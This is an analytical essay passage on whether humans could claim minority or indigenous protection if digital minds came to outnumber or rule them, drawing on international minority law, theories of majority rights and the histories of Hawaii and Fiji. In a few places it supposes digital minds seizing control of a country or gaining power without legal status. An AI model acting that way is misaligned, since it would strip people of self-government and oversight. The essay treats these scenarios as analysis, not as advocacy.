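Suppose that one million digital minds exist and that their number grows 4.6-fold every year. There would be about 2.1 billion after five years and 9.5 billion after six, compared with about 8.3 billion humans today. The two populations would be equal after *t* years, where

1,000,000 × 4.6^*t* = 8,300,000,000

which gives *t* = ln 8,300 ÷ ln 4.6, or about 5.9 years. Human births make almost no difference. If the human population kept growing by a little under one per cent a year, it would hold its lead for about 12 more days. Three years after losing the lead, humans would be roughly one in a hundred.

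The growth rate comes from *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026), in which the research group Epoch AI estimated how much capacity all AI chips sold to date have for running agents. This capacity, which is separate from the computing power used to train models, rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch expects this growth to slow. A running agent is not necessarily a mind with moral status, and nobody knows how much hardware such a mind would need. The calculation therefore shows how quickly a population could grow if it kept pace with the hardware, and is not a forecast. But the conclusion holds even if the assumptions change a lot. The process takes about ten and a half years if it starts with a thousand minds instead of a million, and 13 years if a million minds only double every year.

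World totals may matter less than national ones, because lawyers compare a minority with the population of its own state. In *Ballantyne v. Canada* (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee held that English speakers in Quebec were not a minority under Article 27, since English speakers were a majority in Canada as a whole. Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people, so a million digital minds there would outnumber the humans. A country that banned data centres might have no digital inhabitants, and in that case its humans would not be a minority even if digital minds outnumbered humans a thousand to one elsewhere.

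Many digital minds might also exist too briefly to be counted in a population, if owners replace them as quickly as Shulman and Bostrom think plausible. Census offices generally count people who have lived in a place for most of a year or intend to. A billion minds that each lasted a week would not meet that standard, although at any moment they might outnumber the people in Europe.

These figures don't measure power. Billions of digital minds might obey their owners, while one that controlled a country's electricity and weapons could rule everyone in it.

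### Who counts as part of the population

Humans would not automatically become a legal minority if digital minds outnumbered the world's 8.3 billion people. Capotorti and de Varennes both compare a group with the population of a state, and AI systems do not belong to any state's population. Some American legislatures are trying to exclude them permanently.

AI systems have no rights or duties of their own under American law. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, and that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. The first of these laws, Idaho's, had little to do with AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) recounts that Tammy Nichols, the representative who proposed it, warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves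 and brothels staffed by robots. The law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, which it lists alongside bodies of water, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects.

Newer bills deal with AI directly. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a law in September that would deny AI legal personhood and stop people from using it to avoid criminal liability. Some sponsors also give religious reasons. The sponsor of Ohio's bill, for example, argues that only humans bear God's image.

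The laws change little for now. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost objects that none of the laws or bills he examined has an expiry date, provides for scientific review, or distinguishes today's AI from future AI.

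These laws are still very strong evidence that humans are dominant. Legislatures made up entirely of humans are deciding whether another kind of being could ever hold rights, and those beings have no vote. Many individual humans have very little power, but so did many poor white South Africans under apartheid, who still belonged to the dominant group.

Law is only one source of power, and humans could lose the others first. AI Frontiers notes that the bans do not settle whether AI agents could run a company, which is itself a legal person. It also acknowledges that a sufficiently capable AI might gain wealth or political influence without any legal status. Humans could then become non-dominant in practice while Utah's statute still denied AI legal personhood.

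Humans would not be a minority in law, however, unless the state recognised digital minds as residents, as it does people. If Utah housed a billion digital minds, its 3.5 million humans would still be its whole legal population. Even giving the minds legal personhood would not change that, because companies have legal personhood and no census counts them as inhabitants.

An official count can be wrong. Until a referendum in 1967, Australia's constitution excluded Aboriginal people from counts of the country's population, even though they were part of it. The Human Rights Committee has said that whether a minority exists depends on objective criteria, not on a government's decision. By analogy, digital minds might belong to a population whether or not the state recognized them. But humans who used that argument to claim they were outnumbered would have to accept that the digital minds were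 people.

### Four situations

The table shows how humans would be classified in four situations. It assumes that digital minds count as part of the population once they exist in large numbers. It also assumes that humans meet every other condition, including the shared ethnic, religious or linguistic traits that definitions of a minority require, although humanity as a whole lacks them. The ILO treaty has no column because the result under its definition would be the same in every row.

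| Situation of humans | Non-dominant, as Martínez Cobo requires? | Minority on Capotorti's two tests? | Minority on de Varennes's test of numbers? | Experience of subjugation, as in Daes's fourth factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority and in power, as now | No | No | No | No |
| Outnumbered but in power | No | No | Yes | No |
| Outnumbered with equal rights | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Outnumbered and subjugated | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

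Humans who were outnumbered but in power would resemble white South Africans under apartheid. Whites were about a fifth of the population when apartheid began in 1948 and about an eighth when it ended in 1994, and they controlled the government, the army and most of the land throughout. Capotorti's second test, non-dominance, is meant to exclude such groups. A test of numbers alone would include the Afrikaners, the Afrikaans-speaking part of the white population. There is some case for including them, because an Afrikaner's right to speak Afrikaans never depended on denying anyone else a vote. Whether a ruling group deserves any protection beyond the right to use its language is a separate question.

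Daes also argues that when a small group oppresses the rest of the population, the state may not invoke national unity and territorial integrity against a legitimate liberation movement. If digital minds have the moral status of people, and a government run by a human minority denies them any say, that government might have no good legal grounds for opposing a digital movement for independence. This extends her argument well beyond the cases she had in mind, but the argument does not depend on the oppressed being biological.

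The Afrikaners also show that past subjugation can't support a claim to indigenous status on its own, because a group that has suffered under one power can still oppress others. Britain conquered their republics in the war of 1899 to 1902, and about 28,000 Boer civilians, most of them children, died in British camps. Afrikaners have their own language and a strong sense of being a people. Taken literally, Daes's fourth factor covers them, since past subjugation is enough to meet it, yet they went on to subjugate others.

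Afrikaner and Rehoboth Baster delegates attended the UN Working Group on Indigenous Populations in the 1990s. The Basters are a small Afrikaans-speaking people in Namibia with African and European ancestors. The two groups have also been allies in the Unrepresented Nations and Peoples Organization (UNPO), which is not a UN body. In *Afrikaner*, an interview on UNPO's website, a delegate of an Afrikaner party agreed that his people were far better off than some other members. Some Afrikaners now present themselves as a minority. In November 2025, the Afrikaner civil rights organisation AfriForum took its complaints about farm murders and a land expropriation law to the UN's Forum on Minority Issues (AfriForum, 2025).

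Since 1994, white South Africans have been a minority with equal rights. Whether they are non-dominant depends on the kind of power in question. They lost control of the government, but a government audit in 2017 found that they still owned 72 per cent of the farmland held by individuals. Humans might likewise have one per cent of the votes and most of the property, at least for a while, so the table lists non-dominance as "arguable".

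Humans might have some influence even with one per cent of the votes. If digital voters split evenly between two parties, humans could decide every election, and both parties would court them. But if the digital voters were mostly copies of a few minds and voted alike, humans could never outvote them. AI Frontiers warns of one such case, in which one company creates huge numbers of digital voters. Daes thought that a people's right to self-determination could be satisfied within a democratic state, provided that the people had an effective voice through its own representatives and suffered no discrimination. Humans would hardly have an effective voice if their votes could never affect the result.

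The law gives limited help to a group that has lost only its influence. The Rehoboth Basters moved from the Cape to central Namibia around 1870 and long governed themselves under their own laws. When Namibia became independent in 1990, they lost their self-government and the state took over their communal land. In *Diergaardt v. Namibia* (2000), the Human Rights Committee accepted that the community's influence on public life might have declined, but found no proof that this had harmed its members' individual right to take part in public affairs. A similar claim by humans who kept their votes but lost control of the state would probably fail too.

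The Basters' complaint about land failed too. They had been linked to the land for about 125 years, but the Committee did not think this relationship had given rise to a distinctive culture. The Committee did uphold their complaint about language, finding that the government had discriminated against them by telling its officials not to use Afrikaans with them, even on the telephone and even when the officials spoke it well. A digital state would be open to a similar complaint if its officials could speak every human language but had orders to answer only in machine code.

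Humans would have the strongest claim to protection if they were outnumbered and subjugated, because they would then pass every test in the table. They would also be least able to enforce that claim.

The four situations leave out the possibility that humans lose power while they are still the majority. Black South Africans were a majority without power under apartheid. They met Martínez Cobo's condition about power but failed both Capotorti's and de Varennes's tests of numbers, and they demanded majority rule, not protection as a minority. If a small number of digital minds seized control, humans could make the same demand. Giving everyone an equal vote would restore human government, but only until digital minds outnumbered humans. The same rule would then keep humans out of power.

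In Bolivia, people who identified as indigenous were a majority and came to hold national office, but some indigenous peoples still had little power. In the 2001 census, 62 per cent of those aged 15 and over said they belonged to an indigenous people. Voters then elected Evo Morales, who is Aymara, as president, and in 2007 Bolivia wrote the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples into law. In 2011, his government tried to build a road through the territory of several small lowland peoples, and police used tear gas to break up their protest march. Many of the road's supporters were Quechua or Aymara coca growers from highland families.

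Non-dominance has to be judged one people at a time. Indigenous Bolivians as a whole had gained power, while the lowland peoples had not. By the same reasoning, the fact that humans rule the Earth does not weaken the claims of the Sami or the San, who rule very little of it. Bolivia also shows how unstable the numbers can be. In the 2012 census, the indigenous share fell to about 41 per cent because many people answered differently, and not because of an epidemic or mass emigration.

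### Fear of subjugation

Except in the worst of these situations, humans have no experience of subjugation by digital minds. They may have good reason to expect it, and waiting for it would be a poor strategy, because they would then need help from the government that was mistreating them. Perhaps a well-grounded fear of subjugation could substitute for having experienced it.

Refugee law already protects people who have not yet been harmed. The 1951 Refugee Convention requires a "well-founded fear of being persecuted", so someone who escapes before the police arrive qualifies as readily as someone who escapes afterwards. Requiring past persecution would expose people to the harm the law is meant to prevent.

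Indigenous rights also offer a partial precedent for protecting a people before it is subjugated. Governments in South America recognise peoples in the Amazon who avoid all contact with outsiders, and try to keep loggers and missionaries away from them. No state has governed these peoples in practice, so the protection is largely meant to prevent harm. The precedent is only partial because some of them are probably descended from people who fled slave raids during the rubber boom. But officials would be right to protect an isolated people without that history too, because they know that contact brought measles and influenza that killed many of its neighbours.

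Humans have no neighbours who have already met a digital majority, so their evidence would have to come from arguments like Shulman and Bostrom's about wages and votes, or from how the first digital minds to hold power behave. This evidence could be good enough to act on, though it would be less direct than the deaths of people in a neighbouring community.

South African history gives a better reason for caution. White politicians won elections by warning of the *swart gevaar*, or "black peril", and defended apartheid as the only way for a small people to survive among a large one. If expecting subjugation were enough to make a group indigenous, white South Africans could have claimed the status while they were subjugating everyone else. When majority rule came, they kept their votes, and most kept their homes. Many had been sincerely afraid, but mostly of losing a position they should never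 have had.

A test based on fear would therefore need at least two conditions. An outsider must be able to confirm the danger from evidence, and the danger must be mistreatment, not the loss of control over others. Humans might meet both conditions if they feared starvation or eviction, but they would fail the second if their complaint was that digital minds would no longer work for them without pay.

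Even with these limits, expected subjugation fits some accounts of indigenous peoples better than others. Daes's factors are only guidance, so a human claim could survive without the fourth one, and a credible threat might add some weight. For Barume, who understands the status as redress for historical injustice, a threat isn't enough, because there is nothing yet to redress. His argument is stronger for the return of land, since land can't be returned before it has been taken. It is weaker for rights to keep land and to refuse projects on it, which are most useful before any harm has been done.

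A refugee can also lose protection under the 1951 Convention if conditions at home change enough that she no longer has reason to be afraid. Daes wanted a people to keep indigenous status even if its position improved, because it would still have its history and its ties to the land. If humans were protected only because they feared a digital majority, their protection would have no such basis. If that majority treated them well for long enough, it would be reasonable to ask whether they still needed protection.

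## Can a group that makes the law claim a minority's protection?

Daes concluded that indigenous peoples differ from others only in having been unable to take part in building the modern state. If so, their special rights partly make up for that exclusion. Humans as a group have had all the say in building modern states, although many of them, including the Sami, had very little.

Building the state has also served as an argument for ruling it. Bauböck (2022), in *Cultural majority rights*, recalls that national majorities once justified their dominance, when asked, as the natural prerogative of those who had built the state and therefore owned it. Humans could say this to digital minds more truthfully than any nation has said it to a minority, since digital minds had no part in founding today's states. But this is an argument for keeping power, and minority protection exists to restrain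 whoever has power, so the same group can hardly claim both at once.

### How minority protection works

In a democracy, a group that dislikes a law can usually try to win the next election. Minority protection is for groups that can't win because too few people will ever vote with them. It therefore prevents an ordinary vote from taking away some things, such as their language and religion. An article on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2019) argues that democracy is robust only as long as the people who lose a vote can bear to lose it. That requires strong basic rights, rules that keep the competition for power open, and independent courts that will rule against the majority.

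The duty to protect a minority falls on a state that other people control. French speakers in Ontario, for example, hold their rights against a government whose voters mostly speak English. A group's rights are much weaker against a government it controls, because the group can repeal them as soon as they become inconvenient.

Someone outside the majority must also be able to check what the state does. In the 1980s Bernard Ominayak, chief of the Lubicon Lake Band in Alberta, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about oil and gas development on land where his people hunted and fished. As Daes recounts, the Committee found that Canada had violated Article 27, and held that the article protects economic activities that are part of a community's culture. The Committee ruled in 1990, but the band did not reach a land settlement until 2018. In 1980 an Aboriginal delegation told a UN body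 that Australia had failed to protect a sacred site at Noonkanbah from exploratory oil drilling, but the drilling went ahead.

While humans rule, humanity as a whole neither has nor needs a minority's protection. Every voter is human, so no other group can outvote humans. Humans already run the governments that would have to protect them, and the judges would be human too. If digital minds existed and counted as persons, they would be the ones who needed protection, since they would have no votes, would live under a state that others controlled, and could complain only to humans.

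If humans lost power, they would need protection as soon as they could no longer win a vote. The state's existing duties would probably remain, because a treaty binds a state whoever its voters are. Canada would still owe its minorities their rights under Article 27 if most Canadians were digital, although the article would help French speakers more readily than humans in general.

Outside review would be much harder to keep. It works because different groups are in the majority in different countries. States elect the Human Rights Committee's 18 members, most of whom have no stake in Alberta's oil. If every state had a digital majority, the Committee might consist entirely of digital minds, and no outsider would hear a human's complaint. Humans would need to keep control of a few states, or at least the right to choose some of the members.

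Even a working system of review can fail. Boris Tsilevich defended minorities for decades in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which monitors human rights. In T-invariant's *Russia Has Destroyed the Council of Europe’s System for Protecting Minorities* (2026), he explains how security concerns dismantled that system and says the era of minority rights has effectively ended. National courts can sometimes still protect minorities. In 2023, he secured the right to use Russian in higher education at private universities through Latvia's Constitutional Court.

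### The case for majority rights

Some scholars argue that a majority may need protection while it still governs. The legal scholar Liav Orgad made this case in *The Cultural Defense of Nations* (2015), a book about immigration, and summarised it in Verfassungsblog's *The Law of Majorities* (2016). Liberals since Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill have worried about what majorities do to others and assumed that majorities can take care of themselves. Orgad thinks this assumption is no longer safe. Minority rights are often justified on the grounds that people need their culture for their identity and personal autonomy, and he sees no reason why this should be less true of members of a majority.

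Orgad describes four kinds of "needy" majority. A diminishing majority is shrinking, partly because of immigration, and may lose its hold on the core of its culture. A regional-minority majority, such as the Latvians, dominates its own country but lives beside a far larger neighbour. A minoritized majority, a term he takes from Will Kymlicka, once lived under another nation's rule and still thinks of itself as a weak minority, as the Slovaks do in relation to Hungarians. A victimized majority, such as Israel's Jews, has a long history of persecution.

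Digital minds have never ruled or persecuted humans, so humans could not claim to be a minoritized or a victimized majority. They might form a regional-minority majority in a country that kept digital minds out while billions of them ran in neighbouring countries. De Waal and Duyvendak (2022), in *The majority oppressed?*, reject most of the case for majority rights, but they think local majorities may have good reason to defend their culture against outside pressure from globalisation, for instance by subsidising their own arts.

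The idea of a diminishing majority fits humans best. Orgad's critics doubt that any European majority is in real danger, and he concedes that panic exceeds the threat in several countries. That objection would be much weaker for humans if digital minds multiplied as fast as the hardware for running AI has recently grown.

But the majority Orgad wants to protect consists of the people who share a state's basic constitutional principles, whatever their descent. It may defend only those principles, and only if they are just. Newcomers must accept them as law but don't have to identify with them. On this definition, a digital mind that believed in Iceland's constitution would belong to Iceland's majority, and an Icelander who wanted a dictatorship would not. The theory would protect the constitution against hostile newcomers, but not humans as such. The sociologist Christian Joppke made a similar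 criticism of Orgad's European argument in Verfassungsblog's *Majorities Need No Rights* (2016). He wrote that with so many restrictions, majority rights add almost nothing to the individual rights that liberal constitutions already give everyone.

A later paper by Orgad and the sociologist Ruud Koopmans gives more support to the human claim. In *Majority-minority constellations* (2020), they distinguish "homeland majorities" from "migratory majorities" like those of the United States and Australia, whose ancestors came from elsewhere. They describe the majorities of the Old World as indigenous, and argue that theories of multiculturalism have neglected this distinction. Relative to digital minds, even Americans might count as part of a homeland majority, since their species evolved on this planet.

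It matters, though, whether the newcomers also have a homeland. If Turkish disappeared from Germany, it would still be spoken in Turkey. Joppke, summarising Kymlicka, says that when immigrants leave home, they waive any right to have their old society rebuilt in the new country. Digital minds would have left no society behind, and if their culture disappeared from the Earth, it might not exist anywhere.

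### What a shrinking majority may do

A majority can appeal to a homeland or to past persecution even while it is growing. Two other arguments require that it be shrinking, and they lead to different policies. In *Anticipatory minority rights for majorities turning into minorities* (Verfassungsblog, 2016), the political scientist Costica Dumbrava advises a majority that fears becoming a minority to support generous minority rights now, since it will need them later. He thinks minority rights make up for past wrongs and present disadvantages, whereas majority rights serve to keep a group dominant.

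In a rejoinder, Orgad (2016) argues that a group that follows this advice might, once outnumbered, be unable to sustain its culture with the limited powers that minorities usually have. In that case, he argues, it may defend its position as the majority. He adds that Kymlicka's theory protects vulnerable cultures whether or not anyone has wronged them. He also quotes Kymlicka's remark that English speakers in the United States would mobilise for their language, as minorities do, if French or Spanish speakers outnumbered them.

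Kymlicka's example supports Dumbrava's position at least as much, because the English speakers in it are already a minority when they start to campaign. Kymlicka does not accept that a threatened sense of nationhood calls for majority rights. In *Nationhood, Multiculturalism, and the Ethics of Membership* (2022), he argues that minorities suffer "membership penalties" because people use ideas of nationhood to judge who belongs to a society, and that minority rights are a remedy. Digital minds would face such penalties in a society that expected good citizens to raise children and grow old. If digital minds became the majority and redefined good citizenship, humans would start to face them.

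Orgad's worry about acting too late is more serious for humans among digital minds than for Danes who became a minority in Denmark, because the Danes could still follow what the majority was doing. If digital legislators thought 1,000 times faster than humans, they could get through a year of debate in under nine hours, and a human member entitled to speak might miss it all while asleep. This is a good reason to act early, which Dumbrava also wants to do. He and Orgad disagree about whether the aim is to stay in charge or to be safe after losing power.

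In *Populist Multiculturalism*, the political theorist Alan Patten explains why staying in charge is harder to justify. Orgad relies on a right to keep one's culture, but Patten thinks people have a right only to have their culture treated fairly, which normally means the state should recognise each culture equally. A general majority right would make the law less accommodating to everyone else. Patten accepts three exceptions, and each would work differently for humans.

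The first case concerns a majority that a minority used to rule. Black South Africans took over a state whose universities and street names still reflected white rule, so they may claim special recognition until the balance is fairer. If digital minds became the majority, they would inherit parliaments, holidays and school curricula designed for humans. They would then hold this right, and humans would be in the position of white South Africans.

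Patten also allows a majority to solve a collective action problem. In Quebec, parents may want French to survive but still be tempted to educate their own children in English, since one child makes no difference. The government may then restrict everyone's choice to secure something most of them want. Patten mentions communities that forbid the sale of land to outsiders for a similar reason. Such rules would help humans address the gradual loss of land through voluntary sales, which the principle of prior occupancy could not prevent. A town could ban sales to data centres even though each owner would gain by selling. But Patten thinks such rules become unfair if many people do not value the culture or if the rules burden them too heavily. A farmer who has no pension and receives a very good offer might object on both grounds.

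His last exception lets the majority consider its own culture in decisions that a state could make either way without wronging anyone, such as whether a small country should join the European Union. The best example may be whether to create digital minds at all. Deciding not to create a mind turns nobody away, unlike refusing an immigrant who may have urgent reasons to come. A human government could therefore limit the creation of digital minds for the sake of human culture, provided it gave proper weight to people who would benefit from their work, such as patients waiting for a cure. It would have much less freedom once the minds existed.

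In his account of cultural loss, Patten argues that a culture can change a great deal without being lost, as long as its members still control how the next generation grows up. This also makes that control more useful for humans to watch than their share of the population. By this standard, human culture could survive among billions of digital minds that humans trained. The danger would come when digital minds trained their successors without human involvement, which could happen while humans were still the majority.

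Bauböck objects to majority rights altogether. He argues that in a working democracy, shifting coalitions decide on behalf of all citizens which parts of the public culture to protect, so a national majority cannot legitimately vote itself privileges. His argument would not stop a parliament from protecting humans today, because all its citizens are human. It would matter once digital minds became citizens, because the same law would then favour some citizens over others.

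### Majorities that call themselves indigenous

European nationalists have already claimed indigenous status for majorities that govern their own countries. On BBC television in October 2009, Nick Griffin, leader of the far-right British National Party, said that the English, Scots, Irish and Welsh were the "aborigines" of the British Isles and had been there for 17,000 years. His party admitted only people it called "indigenous Caucasian" until a legal challenge by Britain's equality commission forced it to change its rules in 2010. Griffin's prehistory was also wrong, since ancient DNA suggests that people who began to arrive about 4,400 years ago replaced around nine-tenths of Britain's gene pool within a few centuries.

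More sophisticated versions borrow the language of multiculturalism. Patten notes that the French writers Alain de Benoist and Renaud Camus, who have influenced white nationalists, write about preserving cultures and celebrating difference. He replies that a race is not a culture in the relevant sense, because people of the same race need not share an upbringing that sets them apart from others. A white child in Leeds, for example, has the same teachers and watches the same television as the Pakistani-British child at the next desk. De Waal and Duyvendak add that theories of majority rights tend to "freeze" the majority by treating immigrants' descendants as outsiders and ignoring how far they have integrated.

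A human claim would resemble Griffin's in some uncomfortable ways. It would come from a group that holds power, defines itself by descent and regards the growth of another group as a threat. The main difference is that immigrants' descendants need the same air, food and housing as everyone else, and digital minds do not. This difference supports a claim to breathable air and enough food, but not a claim that Parliament should remain human.

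India's history gives some support to its objection that indigenous status could encourage local chauvinists. In Bombay, the Shiv Sena party built its support from 1966 by campaigning against migrants from southern India and demanding jobs for Marathi-speaking "sons of the soil". Kingsbury warned that abuses can be hard to restrain once a dominant group bases its power on being indigenous. By that reasoning, the worst time to recognise humanity as an indigenous people would be while it still ruled, because it could use the status to deny digital minds any rights.

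### The comparison with racial supremacy

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would be akin to racial supremacy, and calling the protection something else would not answer that question. Under their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, otherwise identical minds have the same status whether they run on neurons or silicon. A law that gave an uploaded woman a lower status than her biological twin would plainly violate this principle.

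Many digital minds would be nothing like an uploaded woman. Some might differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and it is not supremacist to treat beings differently because they need different things. A government could guarantee clean water to humans and a steady power supply to digital minds without ranking either group above the other. But different needs don't show that humans should get more. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such differences don't excuse discrimination against minds very similar to ours, or against minds whose needs carry more moral weight. A super-beneficiary could also cite its different needs to claim the humans' share.

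Humans' special ties to one another might justify giving them more than digital minds. States generally spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, and few people call this racism, although some philosophers object to it. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that such ties would extend to digital minds who had become part of human society as administrators, factory workers or personal assistants. A nurse in Oslo might work with a digital colleague every day and never meet anyone from Paraguay. On this reasoning, she has more reason to favour her colleague than a Paraguayan, so the argument supports protecting mixed communities more than it supports protecting the human species.

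Humans could also appeal to their bargaining power. Shulman and Bostrom mention that, on some theories of morality as a contract, a group with great power over digital minds would be entitled to a large share of resources. They also warn that this approach comes perilously close to "might makes right". Humans would be foolish to rely on this argument, because it would stop working for them as soon as they lost power and would then support the digital minds.

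Shulman and Bostrom offer a better comparison, to minorities that most people think it acceptable to support at unusual expense, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. None of these has to be worth more than anyone else to deserve this support. The royal family may be the closest to the human case, because its ancestors once made the law and it kept its palaces after losing that power.

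### Telling a privilege from a safeguard

The same rule can be a safeguard or a privilege, depending on who holds power at the time. A ban on taking land from humans without their consent would protect a human minority from eviction. But if humans still governed and owned all the land, the ban could also leave digital minds with no place for the hardware they run on.

One way to tell whether humans are asking for a safeguard or a privilege is to rewrite the rule so that it protects whichever group is outvoted or has no vote, and then ask whether humans would accept it now, when it would protect digital minds. If they want the rule only when it protects humans, they are asking for a privilege. This test is an inference from Dumbrava's advice to shrinking majorities and from Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion that a rule for digital minds should also be acceptable between humans in a similar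 position.

A law that let only humans vote would fail the test. Rewritten to apply to whichever group rules, it would let that group deny everyone else a vote, and nobody who expected to be outnumbered would agree to that. A ban on cutting off what an outvoted group needs to live could pass, but it would be expensive because companies could no longer erase old digital minds to make room for more profitable ones. The same ban would later stop a digital government from letting humans starve to save electricity. Humans would also have to let nonhumans hear the digital minds' complaints if they wanted outside review for themselves later.

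Neutral wording can disguise a privilege. Orgad gives the example of European rules that set a minimum age of 24 for admitting a foreign spouse. They are supposed to prevent forced marriages, but he calls them "legal white lies" designed to keep out unwanted immigrants. A law against copying oneself without limit might look equally dishonest, since it would apply to everyone but affect only digital minds. One test is what humans would do if they could copy themselves too. Shulman and Bostrom expect that they would change the constitution to stop people from winning elections by creating voters, perhaps by making each person share a single vote with their copies. The limit on copying would therefore pass the test. A rule that every voter must have a biological mother would fail because its only purpose is to exclude digital minds.

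Humans could also lose part of their claim through what they do while they rule. Patten suggests that members of a formerly dominant minority may forfeit their right to equal recognition if they took part in past injustice or failed to reform the parts of their culture that supported it. Humans who had spent decades making digital minds work without pay and deleting them when they became obsolete could hardly insist that a digital government honour human holidays and teach human history. They would still have a right to food and shelter, since Patten's argument concerns only the recognition of their culture. The argument also would not apply to children born after the abuse had ended.

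## Four peoples who faced being outnumbered under rules made for them or by them

Several peoples have become a minority in their own country under rules meant to protect them. A native government wrote the rules in Hawaii, and a colonial governor wrote them in Fiji. In the Northern Mariana Islands and New Caledonia, local leaders negotiated them with a much larger state. The table shows how each native people's share of the population changed.

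| Place | Native people | Share of the population by census |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Native Hawaiians, including those of mixed descent | 97% (1853), 55% (1884), 45% (1890), 36% (1896) |
| Fiji | Indigenous Fijians | 90% (1881), 54% (1921), 42% (1966), 51% (1996), 57% (2007) |
| Northern Mariana Islands | Chamorros and Carolinians | 34% (1990), 25% (2000), 29% (2010) |
| New Caledonia | Kanak | 51% (1956), 42% (1976), 39% (2014), 41% (2019) |

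The 2000 and 2010 figures for the Northern Marianas leave out people who reported more than one ancestry, so the true shares were somewhat higher.

### Hawaii: a native government's own rules

In 1840, King Kamehameha III gave Hawaii its first written constitution. It created an elected house of representatives and a supreme court, and declared that the land belonged to the chiefs and people in common, under the king's management. The constitution also helped Hawaii persuade foreign powers that it was a state like their own. A British naval officer seized the islands in 1843 and held them for five months, but Britain and France formally recognised Hawaii's independence later that year.

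In 1848, the king and some 245 chiefs began to replace shared ownership with private titles, in a division known as the Māhele. They did this partly in case a foreign power annexed the islands. Conquerors usually took a government's land but respected private property, so private titles might survive.

These titles protected whoever held them, not Hawaiians as a people. In 1845, thousands of Hawaiians petitioned the king not to sell land to foreigners, but in 1850 the legislature allowed foreigners to buy it outright. Another law that year let commoners claim the plots they farmed, though they ended up with less than one per cent of the land. Sugar planters bought or leased much of the best land from the chiefs and the government. Most of these deals were lawful and voluntary, so the principle of prior occupancy could not prevent Hawaiians from gradually losing land under a law that their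 own legislature had passed.

Hawaii's native population fell from about 71,000 in 1853 to about 41,000 in 1890, mainly because of diseases foreigners brought. Meanwhile, planters recruited labourers from China, Japan and Portugal. Native Hawaiians lost their majority between the censuses of 1884 and 1890.

Native Hawaiians lost control of the government at about the same time, to a group of mostly white businessmen and lawyers rather than to the labourers who now outnumbered them. In 1887 this group, backed by an armed militia, forced King Kalākaua to sign a new constitution that took away most of his powers. It gave the vote to male residents of American or European descent, even if they were not citizens, and denied it to Asians. It also set a property or income test for electing the upper house, which excluded about two-thirds of Native Hawaiian voters. Americans and northern Europeans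 made up fewer than one in ten of the islands' residents. Similarly, the digital minds that took power from humans need not be the ones that outnumbered them.

In January 1893, Queen Liliʻuokalani tried to restore the monarchy's powers with a new constitution. A committee of 13 men, mostly of American or European origin, overthrew her while about 160 American marines and sailors stood by in Honolulu. She surrendered under protest to the United States rather than to the committee, expecting the American government to reinstate her. President Grover Cleveland's investigator concluded that American officials had wronged her, but Congress did not reinstate her. More than 21,000 people signed petitions against annexation, but the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898.

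The king and chiefs had been right about how conquerors behave. The United States took about 1.8 million acres of crown and government land and left private titles alone, but by then planters held many of those titles.

Hawaiians' later protections depended on other people's votes. In 1921, Congress set aside about 200,000 acres for homesteads, which people with at least half Hawaiian ancestry can lease for a dollar a year. In 1978, the state's voters created the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, which manages money and land for Native Hawaiians, and allowed only Native Hawaiians to elect its trustees. Harold Rice, a white rancher, challenged this rule, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000). The Court decided that the state was using ancestry as a stand-in for race, and the Constitution forbids restricting the vote by race. All the state's voters now elect the trustees,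 but the homesteads are still only for Native Hawaiians.

### Fiji: the land stayed, the reserved seats went

Fijian chiefs ceded their islands to Britain in 1874. Arthur Gordon, who became governor the next year, stopped Fijians from selling their land to settlers and governed them largely through their chiefs. He wanted Fijians to stay in their villages rather than work on plantations, so the colony needed other labourers. Between 1879 and 1916, about 60,000 came from India under indenture, a contract that bound them to an employer for five years. By the census of 1946, people of Indian descent outnumbered indigenous Fijians. A policy meant to protect Fijian village life had helped to make Fijians a minority. A human government could make the same mistake if it created digital workers so that its citizens could keep living as before.

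A later governor, Everard im Thurn, lifted the ban on sales in 1905. Gordon, by then a member of the House of Lords, campaigned in London until the government stopped the sales. Today indigenous groups own nearly nine-tenths of Fiji's land. They can lease it to outsiders through a public board but cannot sell it to them.

Fiji became independent in 1970 under a constitution that its leaders had negotiated with Britain. The constitution gave 22 seats in the lower house to indigenous Fijians, 22 to Indo-Fijians and eight to everyone else. The Great Council of Chiefs nominated eight of the 22 senators, and parliament could not change the laws on Fijian land without the consent of six of those eight.

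In April 1987, a coalition with mainly Indo-Fijian support won an election in Fiji. The new prime minister, Timoci Bavadra, was an indigenous Fijian, and the constitution still let the chiefs' senators block any change to the land laws. A month later, Lieutenant-Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka overthrew the government in the name of protecting Fijian interests. Many Fijians sincerely feared for their land, but they had lost only an election, and the land was still protected.

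Fiji's 1990 constitution was meant to protect indigenous Fijians, who feared being outnumbered. It reserved the office of prime minister for them and gave them 37 of the 70 seats in the lower house. Indo-Fijians got 27, although the two groups were about the same size. Tens of thousands of Indo-Fijians emigrated, and indigenous Fijians had a higher birth rate, so by 1996 indigenous Fijians were a majority again.

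In 1996 a commission under Paul Reeves, a Māori former governor-general of New Zealand, reviewed Fiji's constitution and found no basis in international law for treating Fijian political supremacy as a right. The ILO's 1989 treaty, which Fiji ratified in 1998, doesn't support supremacy either. Article 2 requires governments to ensure that members of indigenous peoples benefit "on an equal footing" from the rights that other citizens have. This would protect Fijians from being excluded from office without entitling them to exclude anyone else.

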